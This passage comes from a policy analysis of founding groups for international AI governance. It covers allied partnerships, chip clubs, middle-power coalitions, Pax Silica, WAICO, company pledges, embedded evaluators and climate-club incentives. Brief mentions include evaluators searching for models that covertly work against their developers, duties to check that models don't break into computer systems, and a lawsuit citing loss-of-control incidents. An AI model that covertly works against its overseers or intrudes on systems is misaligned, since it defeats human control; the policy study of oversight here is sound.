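Belfield calls the joint project a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership. Its members would be liberal democracies such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, France and the Netherlands, along with the main American AI companies, ASML and TSMC. They would pre-order a future generation of chips, train one frontier model as a pilot, and decide after each round whether to pay for a bigger one. If the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, and might eventually sell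 them to no one else for a set period. Private developers would then have to join or work with older chips.

Allies would get access to the models but little control over the project. The United States would host the computers, guard them with its own security services and make the decisions. The other members could object or leave but would probably have no vote. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid for different tiers of access. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

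He ranks the partnership above both a private project and a purely American one on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse. He ranks it second to the American project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and they leave out a joint project with China, which he considers "neither feasible nor desirable" because of the risk of espionage.

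One of Belfield's arguments for including allies is that they could share the cost. This argument has weakened since 2024, and the United States now needs its allies' factories more than their money. Belfield expected that by 2030 a single training run might need hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of H100 equivalents, about as many as the world has now or more, and he thought a company would be risking its survival on such a project. But according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), five American companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone.

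### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a club whose members would regulate frontier AI without building it together. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, and most other states could join if they accepted three commitments:

1. Regulate frontier AI at home, under common standards aimed at preventing catastrophes.
2. Share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer members.
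3. Keep dangerous models, and the chips needed to make them, from states outside the club.

Sharing the benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

A central body would publish the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. O'Keefe takes this method from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. To check compliance, the body's experts would inspect members, members would review one another, and the more powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A member that broke the rules could lose its membership and, as a result, its supply of frontier chips and software.

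Most members would fear expulsion, but the United States would not, because its companies design the leading chips and train the leading models. O'Keefe suggests that allies may want procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members, but he doesn't say what they would be. He also concedes that the scheme works best when private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government might regulate its own military projects less strictly.

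### Whether allies would accept deeper rules

Both proposals assume that allies could agree to more than rivals could. The United States and its allies already share intelligence and build weapons together, so they have procedures for protecting each other's secrets. None of them expects to fight another, which makes inspection less threatening. They could also withhold chips from a member that cheated, a penalty the Paris Agreement lacks. O'Keefe reports that the United States and its partners account for over 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain.

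American policy since then has given allies less reason to trust the United States. The Biden administration wrote an export rule that nearly created a chip club. It divided the world into close allies that could buy chips almost freely, embargoed states such as China and Russia, and a large group in between (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it was due to take effect in May 2025.

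In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including British and Japanese customers, until the government lifted the order. An ally that gave up its own AI plans to rely on a project based in the United States would have to consider that this could happen again.

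### How China is meant to respond

Belfield thinks that a rival unable to win the race could accept American dominance, negotiate, or try to coerce the United States through anything from sanctions to threats of military strikes. He hopes that including allies would make negotiation more likely. China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because Washington could hardly get several governments and companies to support one in secret. The partnership could also give China edited safety reports and eventually allow some form of inspection.

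But China may not think it is losing, since its developers are only months behind. The allies would also add little coverage to a cap on training, because none of them hosts an independent frontier developer. An allied pause would therefore have the same six months that Scher and colleagues gave an American one. The allies could lengthen it only by slowing China, mainly through tighter chip controls.

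Those controls might give the allies more time for safety work, but they might also make China hurry. Suppose hurrying raises the yearly risk of a Chinese accident from 2 to 3 per cent for three years. The three-year risk from China rises from 5.9 to 8.7 per cent. If the allied project's risk over that period would otherwise be 10 per cent, the extra time would have to reduce it to about 7.2 per cent to keep the combined risk unchanged, and nobody knows whether extra testing would achieve that.

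The main objection to starting with allies is that the group could become one side of a race. American officials already describe their coalition in these terms. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads it, told the Hudson Institute that the United States would win the AI race and that secure supply chains were one of three fronts on which it had to win. Beijing has little reason to treat a group with that purpose as a neutral safety body.

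O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. He writes that if China built its own chip industry, the club would be seriously weakened unless it admitted China. That may be realistic, but it gives China a reason to build the chips first and negotiate afterwards. A standing offer, with published conditions that China could meet before it was self-sufficient in chips, would avoid rewarding delay.

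### Proposals for middle powers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines a middle power in AI as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy models. The idea that such states should act together gained attention in January 2026, when Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called at Davos for cooperation among democratic middle powers. Emerson (2026), in *A ‘Middle Power Coalition’ and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, argues that Carney's plan can't progress without a major contribution from the European Union.

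The most ambitious plan is to build a third frontier developer. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Paris Peace Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, claims that "AI bridge powers" could train competitive frontier models by pooling their computers, researchers and data. It cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

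Brookings recommends a more modest plan, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool some training runs and computing centres, promise to buy one another's products, and concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids. They would keep using American and Chinese technology but avoid depending wholly on either. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) likewise prefers partnerships based on complementary strengths to pursuing independence.

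A third plan, from some opponents of superintelligence, would use trade to stop the race. Middle powers would ban AI-related exports to any state that refuses an inspection system, stop buying its AI services, and escalate to sanctions and embargoes if it continues dangerous research. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. The population threshold is harder to reach, because the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Australia together have less than a tenth of the world's people. The coalition would also need India or several other populous countries.

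### What leverage middle powers have

Kemp accepts leaving out a great power only if the group changes that power's circumstances enough to draw it in. Middle powers could try to do this through joint development, supplies, markets or expertise.

Joint development would be short of computing power and money. By Epoch AI's figures, about 18 per cent of AI compute is outside the United States and China. That would be about 3.6 million H100 equivalents if the world has 20 million. This is twice what OpenAI uses, but the chips already have owners and customers. If a coalition could reserve a tenth of them, it would have about a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Brookings estimates that even its narrower programme would cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions.

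The coalition would also depend on American technology. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. The Emirati government's large investments still depend on American chips and export conditions, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A middle-power project that came close to the frontier would need the US government's permission to keep growing.

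If the project succeeded anyway, it might make the world less safe by adding another builder that could cause a catastrophe. It would improve safety only if its members used it to bargain, for example by offering to stop if the United States and China accepted limits.

Supplies are a stronger source of leverage, because American companies could not expand their data centres at the present rate without Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. Brookings nevertheless advises middle powers against using this leverage, because the United States could respond by restricting advanced chips, tightening conditions on cloud services or using its security relationships. Belfield doubts that Asian allies could hold out, since they rely on American protection against China. A threat to withhold supplies is therefore most credible from the states that depend least on American defence, but most of those states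 do not control the supplies.

A coalition could also set rules for models sold in its markets. Brookings agrees that Europe's market has changed the conduct of large American technology companies. But in the earlier invented example, members needed more than 60 per cent of the market before a developer would sell only the tested version. The United States and China produce over 40 per cent of the world's output, so if AI sales follow output, a coalition of every other country would have just under 60 per cent. The real threshold could be lower, especially if maintaining a second version cost more. Even then, market rules would not cover the models that companies keep for their own research.

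Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace goes further, arguing that using middle powers' domestic regulation to constrain frontier developers was always marginal and is now counterproductive, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. His view gets some support from the European Union's decision in 2026 to postpone its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

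Expertise seems the most likely source of the kind of feedback that Kemp described. If middle powers paid to develop reliable safety tests and ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, the United States and China could adopt rules more easily. Britain's AISI, which tested Kimi K3 together with its American counterpart, shows that a country without its own frontier developer can do work that a great power wants. But better inspection would only make a cap easier to verify, and a government that wants to win the race would still have that reason to refuse one.

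Military AI provides a small real-world test. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a modest blueprint at earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that governments drafted a more concrete declaration on risk assessment, testing and training at the next summit, and that the United States and China both declined to sign, although it was not binding. A change of American president may explain the American refusal better than the text does, but there is no sign yet that the signatories have persuaded either country to join.

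On present evidence, a middle-power coalition does not meet Kemp's condition for a cap on training, but it could meet it for testing methods and perhaps for some product standards.

### The G7 and the safety institutes

The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. The G7's members are the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada, and the European Union also takes part. That October they issued a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Since 2025, companies have been able to use a framework run by the OECD to publish reports on how they follow the code. The process has no inspectors and no penalties. The governments updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the process in the texts that G7 leaders adopted at their June summit.

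The network of AI safety institutes does more technical work. It first met in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since late 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and have run joint tests on AI models, including tests in different languages and tests of AI agents.

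Belfield hoped that this network would grow into his International AI Agency, but the network still can't make a company submit a model or a government act on a bad result. The American member has also changed its priorities, dropping "safety" from its name in 2025 to become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still worked with Britain on Kimi K3 in 2026, so practical cooperation continues at least between those two.

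### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Its founding declaration is not binding. The group had nine signatories in January 2026, when the United Arab Emirates joined (Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security*). Tanner and colleagues counted 24 after a summit in June. The Philippines expects to sign before the end of 2026, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026).

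Pax Silica's members include most of the states that an allied safety group would need, but its purpose is not to set safety rules. At the June summit, 35 governments signed a statement on the opportunities of AI. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that Helberg told them governments should not approach AI mainly through "the lens of restriction". The group's practical results so far are small, and include a pilot project to speed shipments of AI goods through Panama and a call for funding proposals worth between $1 million and $50 million each. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the group but lists complaints that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico.

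A smaller group within Pax Silica went further on 15 November 2026. Ten governments, the nine signatories from January plus India, set out which technologies and infrastructure they would protect together in the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They also resolved to create working groups, and one of the five proposed would deal with AI security and resilience.

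This fits the usual trade-off between breadth and depth, since the broad group could agree only on general principles. But two of the most important suppliers have not signed the stricter text. The Netherlands belongs to Pax Silica but did not sign the new declaration, and Taiwan has only endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement.

The next day, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to "forming exclusive groupings" and said that all parties should work together on AI (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The American government had issued its new restrictions on Chinese use of chips abroad on the day of the signing, so China's objection to the group is hard to separate from its objection to the controls.

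### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so it can't have begun as a reply to that group. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). They included Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*). China's foreign ministry told Xinhua that founding membership had risen to 38 by 9 November.

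WAICO has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica, because its founders signed an agreement that states ratify. On 6 November China's legislature voted to ratify it (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)), and the foreign ministry said China was the first member to do so. The organisation is still setting itself up in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and the ministry says it will concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. It has not announced any shared tests, inspections or limits on training AI models.

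China is the only founder of WAICO with developers near the frontier. The founders are therefore a poor starting group for safety rules, although WAICO could help China agree on standards with many of the countries that use Chinese models.

Kemp's strategy depends on how the absent power responds. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments that signing up to Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives", as quoted by The Jerusalem Post. Brookings takes China's group, WAICO, to be the immediate target, since Kazakhstan had joined both groups. It was unclear whether the department would send the letter. If the draft reflects American policy, WAICO has led the United States to compete for members, which is the opposite of what Kemp's strategy needs.

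Brookings also points out that the wording could cover a coalition of middle powers with no connection to China. Japan, South Korea and the European Union all belong to Pax Silica, so they could have to choose between that group and one of their own.

### Comparing the possible founding groups

The table compares these groups with the US–China pair. The compute shares come from Epoch AI's figures. The ratings for depth and checking, and the predicted reactions, are judgments based on the evidence above.

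| Group | Frontier capability covered | Depth achievable | Ability to check compliance | Likely reaction of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | All frontier developers; 82% of compute | High in the draft by Scher and colleagues, low in the present talks | Moderate for large data centres, poor for research | Many accept the rules but resent having no say |
| US-led allies | All American developers, no Chinese ones; 72% of compute plus the allies' own | High for testing, low for a cap while China stays out | Good among members, limited to intelligence in China | China builds its own chips faster |
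| Middle powers | No frontier developer; at most 18% of compute | Moderate for products, low for training | Good at home, poor inside American and Chinese companies | The United States threatens to restrict chips |
| G7 Hiroshima process | American developers | Low | Poor, because companies report on themselves | Mostly indifference |
| Safety institute network | American developers | Low for obligations, moderate for shared methods | Moderate for models that testers can obtain | Little opposition |
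| Pax Silica | American developers and most key chip suppliers | Moderate for export controls, low for safety | Moderate for shipments, none for training | China objects and competes for members |
| WAICO | Chinese developers; about 10% of compute | Low | None so far | The United States discourages its partners from joining |

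## Whether firms should be members

Treaties bind states, but companies build the leading AI systems. Anyone designing a founding group therefore has to decide how companies take part, and has three main options:

1. Bind firms only through their home state, which accepts the rules, turns them into law and punishes companies that break them.
2. Make firms advisers, who explain the technology and comment on drafts but neither vote nor sign.
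3. Make firms signatories, which accept duties in their own name beside the states.

International agreements usually reach firms through their home states. A private company can't ratify a treaty, so firms that wanted to sign would need a companion agreement. Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global satellite network, had two agreements. Governments signed one, and the telecommunications bodies they chose, including the private American company Comsat, signed the other. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that many AI institutions will be open only to states and that others will have companies as formal members.

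Firms could sign an agreement without getting a vote, and giving them votes would be hard to negotiate. If the United States and China founded a group and the five American developers with the most compute also had a vote each, six of the seven votes would be American. Adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI would make the split six to five. But Beijing has much more control over its companies than Washington has over American ones, so it might decide all five Chinese votes while the American companies voted as they pleased.

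### Bremmer and Suleyman's argument

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the developer Inflection AI, made a widely read case for firms as signatories in *The AI power paradox* (2023). They argued that, outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do and who may use them, and that governments neither understand nor control the technology. They concluded that rules that left out the companies would fail, and that involving them early would avoid more burdensome and hostile regulation later.

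Bremmer and Suleyman did not want companies to have the same rights as states. Governments would keep a final veto, settle some questions without companies and guard against regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules in their favour. They also treated AI safety as a weakest-link problem, so they wanted joining to be easy and leaving to put a member at a disadvantage. They did not explain what disadvantage a company would face if it left.

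One of their models supports a weaker role for firms. They based their proposed Geotechnology Stability Board on the Financial Stability Board, which watches for threats to the world's financial system. The Financial Stability Board's members are central banks, finance ministries and regulators. Regulators consult the banks they oversee, but those banks are not members.

In a 2021 essay for *Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Stephen Walt had already disputed Bremmer's broader claim that technology companies are becoming powers comparable to states. Later events support Walt, at least for the United States. According to Fortune (2026), the export controls of June 2026 effectively took two Anthropic models off the market, which shows that a home state can stop a leading developer.

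Suleyman also had a stake in the answer, since his company might have gained a seat. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar objection to a later plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic was leading that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

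These objections are reasons not to give firms power over the rules, but there is still a practical case for involving them. Firms know what happens during training, and they can act before a treaty exists. Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and they had access 33 days later. A treaty can take years to enter into force, as the Kyoto Protocol did.

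There are limits to what companies can do alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI progress.

### What firms have promised so far

Companies have already made three sets of promises that show what their signatures are worth.

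| Promise | Companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 at first and 20 later, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung and Zhipu AI | Publish a safety framework, set limits on severe risks, and not develop or deploy a model that would exceed them |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee |
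| Embedded-evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's |

None of these promises carries a legal penalty.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish their frameworks before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve published frameworks that March. Companies that missed the deadline faced some criticism but no sanction. One of them was Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. Its signature had made the Seoul commitments more inclusive than the later American promises, which no Chinese developer has joined.

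Each company also writes its own framework and can rewrite it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model under third-level protections without publishing the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth. A state, by contrast, would normally need the other parties' agreement to change a treaty obligation.

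President Trump and executives of the six companies signed the one-page White House accord. Each company has to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it names no agency to supervise the companies. The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor or require anyone to publish an audit. A company could hire a lenient auditor, keep a bad report private and still comply with the accord.

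Later talks set deadlines that make delays easier to detect. The companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will only "aim to" have the board committees meet by the January date. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, which would give the government something to enforce.

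### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's pledge went further than the accord. He wanted outside evaluators to check whether a company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic has come fairly close to its pledge. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed.

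Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs approval to publish its review. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the consulting company Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation. These ties are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. A group of evaluators has called for a ban on such commercial ties.

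OpenAI's programme, which it announced on 16 November, is narrower. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
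- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

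In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord calls only for an independent evaluator, so four evaluators with limited access may well satisfy it. A weak agreement signed by everyone can make it easier for a company to retreat from a stronger promise of its own.

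The larger problem is that the companies can end the arrangements. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic's October terms partly address the worry about independence, because METR can publish unfavourable findings, but they don't give METR a bank supervisor's legal power to stay when the company wants it to leave.

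Access that depends on an invitation can also be too short to be useful. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and relied on AI agents to read much of the material. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers acknowledged how much they had delegated to the agents.

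OpenAI faces legal pressure from governments over its conduct. California sued the company in November, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Competition law and capture

Firms that sign a cap on training are agreeing with their competitors to slow down. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that American courts could treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing law on joint research only partly protects such cooperation.

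*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival developers could discuss joint limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Even if the request is sincere, an American waiver would not protect companies from European competition law. Binding firms through their home states avoids most of this problem, because each company then obeys a law instead of making a deal with its rivals.

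Firms can influence the rules without signing them or voting on them. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and then declined to publish it. The companies had in effect advised on rules that independent researchers and other governments could not read. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A founding group could reduce the risk of hidden influence by publishing the companies' advice and consulting experts with no stake in those companies. Voters can't remove a company's directors, which is another reason to leave the final decision to states.

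### When a firm moves abroad

Suppose a founding group caps training, and a company with a million H100s in a member state wants to exceed the cap. It needs to move only a tenth of its computing power to a non-member, because 100,000 H100s could complete a GPT-5-sized run in about eight days, on the assumptions used earlier for hidden chips. The table compares the three options for four ways of moving it.

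| What happens | Bound through home state | Advisers only | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm ships chips abroad | Caught if exports need a licence | Not caught, unless a rival reports it | A breach, caught if inspectors can see chip records |
| The firm rents chips abroad | Caught if the law covers foreign computing and the state can see the contracts | Not caught, unless a rival reports it | A breach, caught if inspectors can see the contracts |
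| The firm sends staff to a foreign subsidiary to do the training | Caught if the law covers subsidiaries and makes the firm report their work | Not caught, unless a rival reports it | A breach if the text covers subsidiaries, caught if inspectors can see their work |
| Staff resign and start a new firm abroad | Mostly missed | Missed, though former colleagues may give a warning | Missed, because the new firm has not signed |

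Home-state rules fail if they cover only training inside the country, so they work better if they apply to the company and its subsidiaries wherever they train. Having the firm sign can achieve the same coverage, but a firm that has decided to move may withdraw its signature.

Detection deters a breach only if the penalty is large enough. If a company gains G by moving and the chance of being caught is p, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only when the penalty is larger than G/p. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, deterring a move worth $10 billion would take a penalty of more than $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Raising the chance to 50 per cent would lower that threshold to $20 billion. Inspectors inside the company can raise p, but only a state can reliably impose the penalty, by fining the company, seizing its assets or barring it from the state's market.

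The present promises would do little if a company moved its training abroad. The White House accord doesn't exempt models trained abroad, but it doesn't require a company to disclose the move. METR's team at Anthropic might notice preparations for a large foreign run. Its work at OpenAI covers one chosen run, so a second run in another country wouldn't be covered.

A founding group would therefore do best to bind firms through home-state laws that apply abroad, and to legally require them to give inspectors access. Firms could advise on the technical rules without voting on them. Voluntary promises from firms are useful while governments write those laws, especially if the promises set dates and let evaluators publish their findings.

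Researchers can still resign. A member state can stop them from taking chips or a model's weights, and can enforce their duty to keep trade secrets, but it can't make them forget what they have learned. If they find money and chips in a country outside the group, only that country's government can regulate their new company.

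## Bringing other states in: incentives and the order of admission

When a company moves its training to a country outside the group, the members' best remedy is to get that country to join, but its government may prefer to stay out. A state that stays out avoids the burden of the rules, still benefits from whatever safety the members produce, and may win business from developers that want to escape regulation. Founders can change its mind by reserving some benefits for members or by penalizing states that don't join. They also have to decide which states to admit first, because later members can change what the group agrees to.

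### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known model of such an arrangement is in *Climate Clubs*, a 2015 paper by the economist William Nordhaus in the *American Economic Review*. Members of his club would keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus preferred this to a tariff based on each product's carbon content, because carbon content is hard to measure and the tariff would be too small to persuade many countries to join, since most emissions come from goods and services that are not traded internationally.

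He divided the world into 15 regions. Each region weighs the cost of the carbon price against the tariffs it would avoid by joining and its own small share of the climate benefit from its cuts. The regions can form 32,768 combinations, so he used a computer to search for clubs that no region wanted to leave or join.

Nordhaus tried target prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton of carbon dioxide and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, the only stable clubs cut emissions barely more than their members would have anyway. At low carbon prices, small tariffs brought in nearly every region. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs, and at $100 a ton even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, reports that Nordhaus arrived at a tariff of 2 per cent.

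Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that a carbon price of $25 costs a country 0.1 per cent of its output and that the cost rises with the square of the price. If the country stays out, it loses the full tariff on its sales to members. The table gives the tariff at which joining and staying out cost the same, for a country that sells a fifth of its output to members and for one that sells a twentieth.

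| Carbon price | Cost of joining, share of output | Tariff needed if 20% of output goes to members | Tariff needed if 5% goes to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| $50 | 0.4% | 2% | 8% |
| $100 | 1.6% | 8% | 32% |

Doubling the carbon price quadruples the tariff needed. The last column could describe a large economy that trades little, or an ordinary one facing a club that is still small. A trade club therefore has the most trouble attracting its first few members and the biggest economies, and it becomes more attractive as it grows.

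Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with their own tariffs. He proposed changing international trade law to permit the club's tariff and forbid retaliation. That change would need the consent of many of the countries the tariff was meant to pressure.

### How far club benefits work in practice

Robert Falkner, who teaches international relations at the London School of Economics, examined three ways a climate club might change a country's calculations.

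A club can offer cooperation that countries want for other reasons, such as saving energy. The Asia-Pacific Partnership, which the Bush administration started as an alternative to the Kyoto Protocol, tried this. It closed after five years with little visible effect on emissions. Its leading governments doubted that climate change was urgent, so the poor result may be due more to those governments than to the club approach.

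A club can also pay countries to take part. Most of the money from the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism went to China, India, Brazil, South Korea and Mexico, and global emissions hardly changed. Falkner doubts that rich countries care enough about the climate to pay for large cuts by their economic competitors.

The remaining method is a trade penalty like Nordhaus's. Falkner expects outsiders to fight it instead of joining, as the United States, China and India did when the European Union announced that foreign airlines would have to take part in its carbon market. He also thinks no leading emitter except perhaps the EU would sign a treaty with such penalties. He concludes that clubs are unlikely to win over a reluctant great power and work best among countries that already want to act, by lowering their costs and helping to keep them to their promises.

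Nobody had built Nordhaus's club when Falkner wrote, so Falkner based his conclusion on looser arrangements and political judgment. The history of the GATT is more hopeful. It began with 23 members and had grown into a WTO of 161 by April 2015, partly because members got lower tariffs and a way to settle disputes that outsiders lacked. But those governments expected to gain from freer trade within a few years, while a country that cuts emissions bears the cost now for a benefit that comes later and goes to everyone.

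*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* sets two conditions for a penalty to work. Members must be willing to impose it, and the target must lose more from the penalty than it gains by breaking or refusing the rules. A heavier penalty makes the second condition easier to meet but the first harder, because it usually harms the members more too. For instance, a state that stops selling chips to a large customer also deprives its own chipmakers of sales.

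### What an AI club could offer

Chips are easier to withhold from non-members than a stable climate is, because sellers can refuse to sell them. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members can get help with civilian nuclear power. The disadvantage of being excluded also grows quickly, because the world's computing capacity does.

That threat has little force against a state that already can't buy the best chips. The United States bars sales of its most advanced chips to China, so a founding group could use chips to influence China only by offering to supply them. Once delivered, the chips would keep running even if China broke the rules. Members could deliver them in instalments, each depending on an inspection, but every instalment would add to what China could do if it left.

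Access to closed models is a weaker attraction for most users, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only about four to seven months. Members would therefore be offering a lead of roughly half a year. That lead is valuable to a bank or hospital defending itself against new cyberattacks, but a state that mainly wants chatbots for its schools could wait for open-weight models to catch up.

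Withholding safety knowledge is a poor way to make membership more attractive, because it can make the members themselves less safe. Suppose two capable states outside the group each have a 2 per cent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe. If members kept their tests and incident reports to themselves, and this raised each outsider's risk to 3 per cent, the yearly risk that at least one of them causes a catastrophe would rise from 4.0 to 5.9 per cent. It would be better to share the methods for testing models and withhold only what would help an outsider build more capable ones, although the two can overlap, since a test that finds a weakness may also show how to exploit it.

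Members could also refuse to license AI services from developers whose home states have not joined. A developer in a small country would lose most of its potential customers if its government stayed out. An American or Chinese developer has a large home market and would lose less, like the economy in the last column of the tariff table.

Most of these benefits appeal more to states that use AI than to states that build it. They could help a group spread common testing standards and keep more states from starting to build AI, but they would do much less to persuade a state that already builds it to join a cap on training.

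### Access that one member can withdraw

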